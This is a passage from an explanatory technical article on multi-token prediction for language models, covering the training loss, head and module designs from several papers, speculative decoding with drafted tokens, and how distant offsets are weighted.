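# Training decoders to predict several future tokens, and what it costs in next-token accuracy

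## What is a multi-step prediction loss?

A multi-step prediction loss is a training objective that scores a language model, at every point in a text, on its predictions of several upcoming tokens. Ordinary training scores only its prediction of the next token. Researchers on large language models mostly call the multi-step version multi-token prediction (MTP) and the ordinary version next-token prediction (NTP). In 2020, MTP was a technique for fairly specialized systems. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020), for example, used it in *ProphetNet* to train a model that writes summaries and questions. It has since become common, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained with it. Some developers use MTP to generate text faster, since the extra predictions can serve as quickly computed guesses that the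 full model then checks together (speculative decoding). The other hope is that training a model to predict further ahead will improve the text it writes.

### Background

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every candidate. In practice, models predict tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A decoder, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, reads tokens from left to right and writes one token at a time, adding each to its context before predicting the next. An encoder-decoder also has an encoder, which first reads a source text, such as a German sentence. The decoder then uses the encoder's representation of that text to write the output, such as an English translation.

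At each position, the decoder's layers turn the tokens so far into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers. A final layer converts the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which yields positive probabilities that add up to one.

The standard training loss, or measure of error, is cross-entropy. Because the training text contains exactly one correct token at each position, cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it was 1/4. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

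Researchers also report the average next-token loss as perplexity or bits per byte, and lower is better for both. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. An average loss of 2.77 gives a perplexity of about 16, as if the model were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the loss per byte of raw text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates it by dividing the average loss by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.77 is about one bit per byte.

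Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, despite its reputation. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) computed it for models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, even though none of the models had been trained. This problem doesn't arise when two models share a tokenizer, and loss, perplexity and bits per byte on the same text then always rank them the same way.

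During training, the model is always given the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text on its own, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

### The loss, one step ahead and several

Write a text as tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, and let $P_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The ordinary next-token loss adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

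$$L_{\text{NTP}} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The multi-step loss adds a second sum, over how far ahead the predicted token lies:

$$L_{\text{MTP}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \log P_\theta(x_{t+k} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $k$ is the offset, the number of places from the last token seen to the token being predicted, so $k = 1$ is the next token. The horizon $n$ is the largest offset in the loss. Setting $n = 1$ and $w_1 = 1$ gives ordinary training, while $n = 4$ adds three predictions at each position. The weight $w_k$ sets how much offset $k$ counts, and designers often apply a discount that gives distant tokens less weight. λ (lambda) is the total weight of the extra terms relative to the next-token term. The formula is the same for an encoder-decoder, but every prediction also depends on the source text.

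In the usual designs, all the predictions share one set of layers, the trunk, and a separate head for each offset turns the trunk's output into a prediction. Because the loss is a sum, every extra term contributes to the gradient of the same trunk parameters that next-token prediction depends on.

A short sentence shows what the formula asks for. Take "She flew to New York yesterday", treat each word as one token, and set $n = 3$:

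| Position $t$ | Tokens seen | Target at $k=1$ | Target at $k=2$ | Target at $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She | flew | to | New |
| 2 | She flew | to | New | York |
| 3 | She flew to | New | York | yesterday |
| 4 | She flew to New | York | yesterday | none |
| 5 | She flew to New York | yesterday | none | none |

Next-token training has five targets in this sentence (the $k=1$ column), while the three-step loss has twelve. The extra targets come from the same text. For example, the model has to predict "York" three times, first from "She flew", then from "She flew to", and finally from "She flew to New", where the task is easy. The columns differ in length because some predictions near the end of the sentence would fall past the last token. Teoh notes that implementations therefore typically average the loss at each offset over its own number of targets instead of taking the plain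 sum.

### How papers count

Papers number the predicted tokens differently, so the same symbol can mean different horizons. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, include the next token in $n$, as in the formula above. Qi and colleagues define $n$ the same way but number the steps from zero, so their step 0 is the next token. Bahuleyan and El Asri (2020), in *Diverse Keyphrase Generation with Neural Unlikelihood Training*, also start at zero, and name the loss after its last step, $K$. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Teoh's paper, the symbol covers only the tokens after the next one.

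| Source | Symbol | What it counts | Value when $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | $n$ | all predicted tokens | 4 |
| Qi and colleagues | $n$ | all predicted tokens, numbered from 0 | 4 |
| Bahuleyan and El Asri | $K$ | the last step, with the next token as step 0 | 3 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | $D$ | additional tokens | 3 |
| Teoh | $K$ | additional tokens | 3 |

The difference matters when researchers compare methods. DeepSeek-V3 used $D = 1$, which looks like ordinary training but is a horizon of two. *LightMTP* (2026) raised DeepSeek's setting to $D = 3$ so that every method in its comparison would learn from the same four positions.

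### Predicting tokens separately and predicting them together

Suppose that in the training data, "She flew to" is followed by "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfect prediction at offset 1 gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 1/2 each. A perfect prediction at offset 2, made from the same three words, gives "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each. But if a program draws the two tokens independently, their probabilities multiply and each of the four combinations gets 1/4, so half the time it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York", which never follow "She flew to" in the data.

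What the offset-2 prediction supplies is a marginal probability, the probability of a token at one place averaged over everything that could stand in between. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) spells out the averaging, which for two steps is

$$P(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{v} P(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},\, x_{t+1}=v)\;P(x_{t+1}=v\mid x_{\le t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $x_{\le t}$ is short for the tokens up to $t$. For "York" the sum is 1 × 1/2 (after "New") plus 0 × 1/2 (after "Los"). A joint prediction assigns a probability to the whole pair instead. By the chain rule it is the probability of "New" times the probability of "York" given "New", 1/2 × 1, so "New York" gets its proper half and "New Angeles" gets nothing.

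More training cannot close the gap. *DA-DLM* (2026) restates a result from translation research that the mismatch between independent predictions and the true distribution is at least the sum of the tokens' separate entropies (their average uncertainty in bits) minus the entropy of the tokens taken together. In the example, each token carries one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, since there are only two cities, so the mismatch is at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, argue that this limit holds even for a network of unlimited capacity. Their evidence that the mismatch hurts in practice comes from diffusion language models, which fill in many blanked-out tokens at once. When they added a component that represents dependencies between the tokens, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics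 problems, rose from 34.0% to 56.4% with 64 steps to write each answer.

Predicting a probability for every possible pair of tokens would remedy this, but the output would be too large. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) points out that two tokens generally require as many values as the square of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about a billion values at every position, and adding a third token multiplies that number by 32,000.

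Readers of the literature have to be careful here, because the formulas often look joint when the models are not. Gloeckle and colleagues first write their loss with the probability of all $n$ tokens together, and then split it into separate terms for heads that work in parallel. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, likewise write the probability of a whole block of tokens, while noting that parallel heads do not take in one another's proposals. A truly joint loss would in fact change little for an ordinary decoder under teacher forcing. The chain rule would turn each block into a series of next-token predictions, each with the correct preceding tokens in view, and the total would be the NTP loss counted $n$ times over, apart from the edges of the text. The multi-step loss is a different task because it withholds the tokens in between.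 (DeepSeek-V3's design withholds them from the trunk and feeds them to small extra modules.)

This does not cause a model to output "New Angeles" when it generates text in the ordinary way, because it uses only its offset-1 prediction and adds "New" to the context before choosing the next word. Gloeckle and colleagues and DeepSeek describe this as the basic way to run their models, with the extra heads or modules discarded after training. The marginals then matter only through their effect on the trunk during training, when its hidden state after "She flew to" must already contain the information that "York" or "Angeles" is probably two places away.

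### The motive, and what to measure

Under teacher forcing, the model is trained at each position to predict only the next token, and it is given the correct token before predicting the one after. Qi and colleagues object that this training has "no explicit bias toward future token planning", and Bahuleyan and El Asri object on similar grounds. The word "explicit" matters because next-token training can encourage planning indirectly. In a transformer, the standard type of decoder, later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, so an error at a later token sends a gradient back to the earlier states that fed it, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add another indirect route in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Every position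 uses the same parameters, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can appear at others where it has no immediate use. Next-token training therefore rewards preparation for future tokens, but only when a later prediction uses it. The multi-step loss rewards that preparation immediately, by scoring the hidden state at position $t$ on tokens further ahead.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on two quantities. The first is next-token accuracy, which here means how well the model predicts at offset 1 on text it has not trained on, as measured by loss, perplexity or bits per byte. A fair comparison excludes the loss terms for later offsets, because they cannot fall as low. For example, after "She flew to", even a perfect model has a loss of one bit on "York" at offset 2, but its loss on the same word falls to zero once it has seen "New".

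The other quantity is the quality of whole outputs that the model writes from its own tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues, for example, run generated programs against tests, check the final answers to mathematics problems, and measure how far summaries overlap with reference summaries. They argue that multiple-choice and likelihood-based tests measure this ability poorly. This argument favors their method, since their four-token model did somewhat worse than the ordinary one on a set of multiple-choice tests, but it has independent support. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that shared one basic network and the same training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. They compared bits per byte on each benchmark's own text with the score on that benchmark. If lower loss reliably meant better results, the correlations would be strongly negative, but they were −0.30 for GSM8K, and −0.28 and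 −0.22 for two programming benchmarks. The models differed in their tokenizers and not in their training losses, so the figures do not carry over directly to MTP. Given these results, though, it is unsafe to infer the quality of a model's programs from its perplexity, because one wrong token can break a program while barely changing the average loss.

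## How does a decoder produce predictions for later tokens?

Training a decoder to predict later tokens as well as the next one requires adding another output layer, another attention mechanism, a few more layers, or extra tokens in the input. These additions differ in how much memory and time they take and in what information a prediction can use. In most designs, the part that predicts "York" two places ahead receives only "She flew to". In others, including the one DeepSeek-V3 introduced, it also receives the correct word in between, "New", which makes the prediction much easier.

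### Extra heads for faster translation

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) introduced extra heads in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* to make a translation model generate text faster. They inserted one feedforward layer, which processes each position separately, just before the output layer of a trained transformer. The new layer turns the hidden state at a position into $n$ vectors, one for each offset, and the original output layer converts each vector into scores for the whole vocabulary. Every prediction depends on the source sentence and the translation so far, but not on the tokens between that translation and the token being predicted.

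The scores for all $n$ offsets did not fit in memory together, so Stern and colleagues trained each batch on one offset chosen at random. This gives the right gradient on average, but each step uses only one of the $n$ losses.

The original model can be frozen or trained further along with the extra heads. Freezing its parameters preserves its next-token predictions, but the extra heads then predict later tokens poorly. With six predictions at a time, the frozen model produced an average of 1.76 usable tokens per step, including the next token, which is always usable. Training the whole model on the new task raised the average to 2.98 but somewhat reduced translation quality. A model trained only to predict the next token seems to hold limited information about later tokens, at least in a form that one added layer can extract.

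### Separate attention, or a separate stream, for each offset

In an encoder-decoder, the decoder consults the source text through attention, which scores each source position for relevance and averages the encoder's states using those scores as weights. Bahuleyan and El Asri gave each offset its own way of consulting the source. Their model, a recurrent network, reads a document and writes a list of keyphrases. At position $t$, the decoder's state $s_t$ scores the source state $h_i$ for offset $k$ as

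$$\tilde{\alpha}^{(k)}_{ti} = s_t\, W^{(k)}_a\, h_i$$

Only the matrix $W^{(k)}_a$ changes with the offset. Every offset uses the same output layer after the softmax and the averaging. All the predictions therefore use the same decoder state, but each can draw on different parts of the document.

The alternative was a separate output layer for each offset, which is much larger than an attention matrix. If the state has 500 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an output layer has 25 million parameters and an attention matrix has 250,000. This saving depends on having a source text for the decoder to attend to, so the design doesn't carry over directly to a model such as GPT, which has no encoder.

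Qi and colleagues instead gave each offset its own path through every layer of the decoder. ProphetNet has a main stream of the usual hidden states and $n$ predicting streams. In each layer, a predicting stream's state at position $t$ attends to itself and to the main stream's states up to $t$. After the last layer, that state is used to predict the token at the stream's offset. The predicting streams start from special tokens rather than words in the text, so they rely on position information to distinguish offsets. The main stream never attends to the predicting streams, so the model still works as an ordinary decoder when they are turned off after training.

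All the streams use the same parameters, so adding streams hardly increases the model's size. It does increase computation, because each offset needs another set of hidden states in every layer. ProphetNet trained 15% faster with $n = 2$ than with $n = 3$, and the results were similar, so Qi and colleagues used $n = 2$ for their main experiments.

### Parallel heads on a shared trunk

Gloeckle and colleagues kept nearly all the computation in the trunk. Each offset gets one transformer layer as its head, and all the heads share an output layer:

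$$P(x_{t+k} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,H_k(F(x_{\le t}))\big)$$

Here $F$ is the trunk, $H_k$ is the head for offset $k$, and $U$ is the output layer. A head can attend to the trunk's output at earlier positions, but it doesn't receive the intervening tokens or the other heads' predictions.

For a fair comparison with ordinary training, one trunk layer was removed for each head added beyond the first. This keeps the number of parameters equal, but the next-token prediction passes through fewer layers. In a 32-layer model with $n = 4$, it passes through 28 trunk layers and one single-layer head, or 29 layers instead of 32. Any loss of next-token accuracy in such a comparison may come partly from this reduced depth.

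They also solved the memory problem that had forced Stern and colleagues to pick offsets at random. The trouble is that the scores for each head are as long as the vocabulary, while the trunk's output is much shorter. Gloeckle and colleagues avoid storing all the scores at once by changing the order of the calculation:

1. Run the trunk once and keep its output.
2. Run one head and the output layer, compute the loss, and carry the gradient back as far as the trunk's output.
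3. Delete that head's scores and do the same for the next head, adding its gradient to the total.
4. After the last head, carry the total gradient back through the trunk once.

The result is exact, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. With vocabulary size $V$ and a trunk output of $d$ numbers, peak memory falls from $O(nV + d)$ to $O(V + d)$. For $n = 4$, $V = 32{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is a drop from about 132,000 stored numbers per position to 36,000, ignoring constant factors.

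In Gloeckle and colleagues' measurements, training with $n = 4$ took 7% longer for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 22% longer for one with 0.3 billion, although they describe the method as having no overhead in training time. They attribute the slowdown to their software, which no longer moved weights between processors while it was computing. The output layer also has to run once for every head, which adds computation even when parameter counts are equal.

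They also tried other heads. Copying the output layer for every offset would take too many parameters in a large model. With a linear head, which is a single matrix with no attention, the trunk has to do almost all the computation. In the causal variant, each head builds on the output of the head before it, so predictions further ahead pass through more layers. The anticausal variant starts with the most distant token and works back to the next one. None of these consistently did better than parallel heads. In the anticausal variant, next-token prediction also depends on all the other heads, so a developer cannot remove them after training.

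Heads of this kind add parameters in proportion to the number of future tokens they predict. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth in a model that reads bytes and learns to group them into segments. One extra head predicts all the remaining bytes of a segment at once, however many there are. Each position in the head starts from a representation of the preceding segment, so attention among the positions does not reveal the bytes the head has to predict.

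### Register tokens

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, add only one learned vector to the network. Their method, MuToR, places a special register token after each ordinary token in the training text except the last. For each text, it picks a random offset between one and a chosen maximum, and trains every register to predict the token that many places ahead.

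Suppose the offset is two, so the register after "She flew to" has to predict "York". All registers share the same learned vector, so the distance must be indicated some other way. MuToR gives this register position number 4, the position of "New", because an ordinary decoder would predict "York" from there. The register attends only to ordinary tokens that come before it, which exclude "New". Ordinary tokens cannot attend to registers. Their hidden states are therefore the same with or without registers, and the finished model runs without them.

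Like ProphetNet's streams, registers pass through every layer of the decoder and use its existing parameters. Gerontopoulos and colleagues point out that ProphetNet requires a lot of computation as the horizon grows, whereas the number of registers stays the same. Training with registers still takes much more computation than usual, because they nearly double the length of each text. To check that MuToR's gains in fine-tuning did not come just from this extra computation, the researchers trained the comparison models for about twice as long, and those models did not improve.

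### Modules that see the tokens in between

DeepSeek-V3's extra modules work in sequence, and each receives one more correct token. Write $h^{(0)}_t$ for the trunk's output at position $t$ and $E(x)$ for the embedding of token $x$, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Leaving out the rescaling of the two vectors, module $j$ computes

$$h^{(j)}_t = \text{Block}_j\big(M_j\,[\,h^{(j-1)}_t\,;\,E(x_{t+j})\,]\big)$$

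The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. The matrix $M_j$ brings the result back to the usual length, and $\text{Block}_j$ is one transformer layer. The shared output layer then predicts $x_{t+j+1}$. After "She flew to", the first module receives "New" and predicts "York". A second module, which DeepSeek-V3 doesn't have, would receive the first module's state and "York", and predict "yesterday".

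The modules share the main model's embeddings and output layer, but each has its own matrix and transformer layer. Teoh measured the overhead of three such modules in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Although each module was only 3.2% as large as the trunk (not counting embeddings), computation per token rose by 26% and training speed fell by 21%. Most of the extra computation probably came from running the output layer three more times. Peak memory rose from 98.3 to 120.7 gigabytes with a standard loss calculation, and from 95.5 to 107.0 gigabytes with software that never stores the full set of scores.

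Later models use different numbers of modules. In an online overview of MTP, Raschka lists three for Step 3.5 Flash and two, with shared weights, for Nemotron 3 Super. Because the weights are shared, Nemotron can apply the same module repeatedly to predict further ahead.

### What the trunk has to encode

Giving a module the intermediate token as input changes what the trunk can learn from the extra loss, because training pushes the trunk to encode only information that helps a prediction and isn't available elsewhere. A module that receives "New" can predict "York" because the two words often appear together, even if the trunk's state after "to" contains nothing about the destination. A parallel head doesn't receive "New", so it depends on the trunk for any sign that a two-word city name is coming.

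The difference between the two tasks has an exact size. With $H$ for entropy, seeing $x_{t+1}$ lowers the smallest possible loss on $x_{t+2}$ by

$$H(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t}) - H(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},\,x_{t+1}) = I(x_{t+1};x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t})$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example with two equally likely cities, it is one bit, the amount by which the loss on "York" falls once "New" is visible.

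A visible token is not always enough to predict the one after it. In "She wanted to see Louisiana, so she flew to New", the next word is probably "Orleans", but the module needs information about Louisiana to predict it. The trunk may have included that information in its state after "to". But the module can also use its own attention layer to get it directly from "Louisiana", and then the trunk gains less from encoding it in advance.

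Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, object to DeepSeek's design on these grounds. Their alternative gives the module the intervening tokens but doesn't let it attend to earlier text. It adds a scaled copy of the trunk's state at one position to the embedding of each intervening token, then runs a single attention layer over these few vectors. Any information about Louisiana must therefore come from the trunk's state after "to". By the chain rule, the predictions together give a joint probability for all the future tokens. Ordinary next-token training also predicts them jointly, but this design must predict the later ones without the trunk's newer states.

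Ahn and colleagues argue that hiding the tokens, as parallel heads do, can also leave the trunk learning too little. In their example of seven bits, the first four are random. If the fourth is 1, the last three repeat the first three, and if it is 0, the last three are the first three reversed, with every bit flipped. After three bits, a parallel head cannot do better than 50% on any of the last three, because they depend on the unseen fourth bit. Training that head therefore doesn't push the trunk to retain the first three bits, whereas a joint predictor that receives the fourth bit does need them. The example counts less against parallel heads than it seems to, though, because one position later the fourth bit is visible, and three parallel heads then need the first three bits as well.

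Ahn and colleagues' experiments support the bottleneck on one artificial task. A star graph has several paths leading out from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the center to a given end. The first step is the hard one because each later node follows from the one before it. They trained small six-layer models on graphs with two paths of five nodes, two paths of ten nodes, and five paths of five nodes. Their design solved all three, parallel heads solved only the first, and DeepSeek's modules struggled. Their design also had the fewest parameters, with 11.3 million for eight extra tokens, compared with 16.0 million for parallel heads and 17.8 million for DeepSeek's modules. Ahn and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and success on star graphs doesn't establish that the bottleneck helps with ordinary text.

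| Design | What the prediction at offset $k$ can use | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | decoder state at $t$ | one feedforward layer that widens with $n$ |
| Bahuleyan and El Asri | decoder state at $t$ and its own view of the source | one attention matrix per offset |
| Qi and colleagues | main-stream states up to $t$, in every layer | one stream of computation per offset |
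| Gloeckle and colleagues | trunk outputs up to $t$ | one transformer layer per offset |
| Gerontopoulos and colleagues | ordinary tokens' states up to $t$, in every layer | one learned vector, and texts nearly twice as long |
| DeepSeek-V3 | trunk outputs up to $t$ and the correct tokens in between | one matrix and one transformer layer per extra offset |
| Ahn and colleagues | trunk state at $t$ and the correct tokens in between | one small attention layer in total |

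### Drafting and checking after training

Developers who keep the extra heads or modules after training use them to draft tokens for speculative decoding. One step with a module like DeepSeek-V3's goes as follows:

1. The main model has read "She flew to" and chosen "New". The module combines the trunk's state after "to" with the embedding of "New" and drafts "York".
2. The main model reads "New" and "York" in a single pass. A transformer can process several known tokens in parallel, so this pass yields its prediction after "New" and also its prediction after "New York".
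3. If the prediction after "New" is "York", the draft stands. The prediction after "New York" then supplies another token, perhaps "yesterday", so the pass has produced two tokens.
4. If the prediction after "New" is "Orleans", the program discards "York" and everything computed from it, and keeps "Orleans". The pass has produced one token, as it would have without a draft.

Stern and colleagues developed the same procedure for parallel heads. They also showed that a single pass can check one set of drafts and produce the next, which nearly halves the number of passes. Parallel heads may draft "New Angeles" because they predict their tokens separately, but the check rejects "Angeles" after "New".

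The example assumes greedy decoding, in which the main model always takes its most probable token. As *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains, the check then accepts a drafted token only if it matches the main model's choice. If the main model samples tokens instead, the check has to preserve the main model's probabilities. *REAL Loss* (2026) gives the standard rule, which accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ is the main model's probability for that token and $q$ is the drafter's.

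Suppose the main model gives "York" 60% and "Orleans" 40% after "New", while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes "York" 80% of the time, and the check accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "York" appears 60% of the time. The rejected proposals, 20% of the total, become "Orleans". The drafter also proposes "Orleans" 20% of the time, and the check always accepts it, so "Orleans" appears 40% of the time and the output matches the main model's probabilities exactly. Overall, the check accepts 80% of drafts, which is the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum_v \min(p(v), q(v))$.

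DeepSeek found that its main model accepted 85% to 90% of drafted second tokens, depending on the subject, so each pass produced 1.85 to 1.90 tokens on average. DeepSeek measured 1.8 times as many tokens per second as without drafting, so drafting and checking added little time.

Drafting more tokens helps only up to a point. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) sets out a simple model in which every draft has the same chance $a$ of passing, and each costs a fraction $c$ of a main-model pass. With $m$ drafts per pass, the speedup is

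$$\frac{1-a^{m+1}}{(1-a)(1+mc)}$$

If $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.05$, drafting three tokens makes generation about 2.6 times as fast, drafting eight makes it 3.1 times as fast, and drafting sixteen makes it only 2.7 times as fast. A drafted token can be accepted only if all the earlier ones are, but drafting it takes time either way.

In practice, a draft token is also less likely to pass the further ahead it is. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *AngelSpec*, saw this in Hy3, a Tencent language model that drafts tokens by applying a single module repeatedly. The main model accepted the second and third drafts much less often than the first. During training, the module had always received correct tokens, but from the second draft on it had to continue from its own guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on its own guesses as well.

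Some published figures count only the accepted draft tokens, while others also include the token the main model generates itself, so they need to be converted before they can be compared. All figures in the table include that token.

| Model | Drafts per pass | Average tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 1.85 to 1.90 |
| 7-billion-parameter models, Gloeckle and colleagues | 3 | 3.50 on code, 3.12 on Wikipedia |
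| 1.2-billion-parameter model, Teoh | 3 | 2.67 on educational web text, 2.60 on mathematics |
| Small test model, Liu and colleagues | 4 | 4.25 on GSM8K, 3.27 on AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) |

The rows still differ in more than design. For instance, Gloeckle and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Teoh sampled. The subject of the text also matters, because code and mathematics usually leave fewer plausible continuations than conversation, although Teoh's model is an exception. More accepted drafts don't always mean faster generation. Teoh's 332-million-parameter model had fewer drafts accepted than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its speedup was larger (1.96 times against 1.74).

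A high acceptance rate also doesn't indicate quality unless the main model checks the drafts. Owodunni and colleagues accepted drafted bytes whenever the drafting head was at least 90% confident. On an instruction-following benchmark, this rule accepted about 62% of the bytes from separate heads and about 46% from the single shared head, but the separate heads gave worse results at similar speeds. Jiang and colleagues keep the main model's check but can loosen it to accept any draft among the model's top few choices, which is faster but may change the output.

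With an exact check, drafting does not change the main model's output, so any change in quality must come from training. Liu and colleagues prevent such a change by freezing the main model while they train the drafter. When MTP is part of pretraining, as in DeepSeek-V3, the extra losses change the trunk and therefore the next-token predictions used to check the drafts.

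## How much weight should distant tokens get?

When the extra losses are part of pretraining, their weights determine how strongly they change the trunk. Published designs range from weighting every offset equally to giving the extra losses a combined weight one tenth that of the next-token loss.

### The weighting rules

The simplest rule sets $w_k = 1$ for every offset, so the next token gets $1/n$ of the total weight. Gloeckle and colleagues use this unweighted sum as their loss, and Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) start from the same sum in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*. Stern and colleagues train on one random offset per batch, which also weights all offsets equally on average.

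Bahuleyan and El Asri use harmonic decay, which divides each loss by its distance:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{k}$$

This gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. (Their own formula is $1/(k+1)$, because they count from zero.)

Qi and colleagues use geometric decay, which multiplies the weight by a constant $\gamma$ at each further step. They number the next token as step 0 and scale the weights to add up to one:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\gamma^j}{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i}$$

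With $\gamma = 1$ all the weights are equal, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ each is half the one before. Qi and colleagues chose $\gamma = 1$ for two predicted tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$ for three. Their main experiments predicted two tokens, so the weights in those experiments were not discounted.

DeepSeek-V3's rule sets one total, λ, for all the extra losses and divides it evenly among them. If $L_k$ is the average loss at offset $k$ and $D$ is the number of extra tokens, the loss is

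$$L = L_1 + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{k=2}^{D+1} L_k$$

DeepSeek divides a total weight, λ, equally among the losses for the extra tokens. It set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. Teoh follows the same rule with λ = 1.0 and three extra tokens, so each extra loss has a weight of 1/3.

The most flexible rule gives every head its own weight, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*. This rule can reproduce any of the others, but the designer has more numbers to choose. Zhao and colleagues also give each head a second loss, with its own weight, that trains the head to match the main model's predictions, so a model with four heads has eight weights.

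The table rescales these rules so that the next-token loss always has a weight of 1. The next token's share of the total is then $1/(1+\lambda)$.

| Rule and setting | Weights by offset | λ | Next token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, $n = 2$ (same as geometric with γ = 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Equal, $n = 4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/4 (25%) |
| Harmonic, $n = 3$ | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 5/6 | 6/11 (55%) |
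| Geometric, $n = 3$, γ = 0.5 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Teoh, $n = 4$ | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, first 10 trillion tokens | 1, 0.3 | 0.3 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3, last 4.8 trillion tokens | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 91% |

The rules differ more as the horizon grows. At $n = 8$, the next token gets 12.5% of the weight under equal weighting, 37% under harmonic decay and 50% under geometric decay with γ = 0.5. Under DeepSeek's rule, its share doesn't depend on the horizon, because adding an offset reduces only the weights of the other extra offsets. Lengthening the horizon in an experiment therefore usually changes the weights too, as in ProphetNet's comparison of horizons, where γ changed along with $n$.

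### Why ratios matter more than absolute size

Qi and colleagues' weights add up to one and Gloeckle and colleagues' add up to $n$, but this difference has little effect in practice. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative of it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

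Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every weight in the loss doubles both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so the step stays almost the same. With plain gradient descent, the step would double, as if the learning rate had doubled.

The ratio between the loss weights can determine whether a training step improves or worsens next-token prediction. Suppose that for some parameter in the trunk, the next-token loss has a gradient of 2 and the offset-2 loss has a gradient of −3. If both weights are 1, the total is −1, and the resulting step makes next-token prediction worse. If the second weight is 0.3 instead, the total is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the step makes it better. Multiplying both weights by ten would change the totals to −10 and 11, but Adam would take the same steps.

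The absolute size of the loss weights still matters a little, because larger weights more often trigger gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. Teoh uses clipping, as do Aynetdinov and Akbik. Teoh trains most of the network with Muon, a newer optimizer that also discards the gradient's overall scale.

A parallel head's own parameters receive a gradient from only one loss, so under Adam a constant discount on that loss cancels out. The head should take steps of about the same size at a weight of 0.1 as at a weight of 1. The discount mainly affects the parameters that several losses share, which are the trunk and usually the output layer.

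A loss's share of the weight also differs from its share of the gradient. Teoh derives the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores, which is the predicted probability of each token, minus 1 for the correct one. In the earlier example of the two cities, a perfect prediction of "York" after "New" has a gradient of zero. A perfect offset-2 prediction gives "York" a probability of only 1/2, so the gradient is −1/2 on the score for "York" and +1/2 on the score for "Angeles". Equal weights can therefore give distant tokens more than an equal share of the influence on the trunk wherever the text is hard to predict.

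### Reasons for a discount

Bahuleyan and El Asri present their discount simply as the intuitive choice. Their ablation study compares training with and without the future-token loss, but doesn't vary the weights within it.

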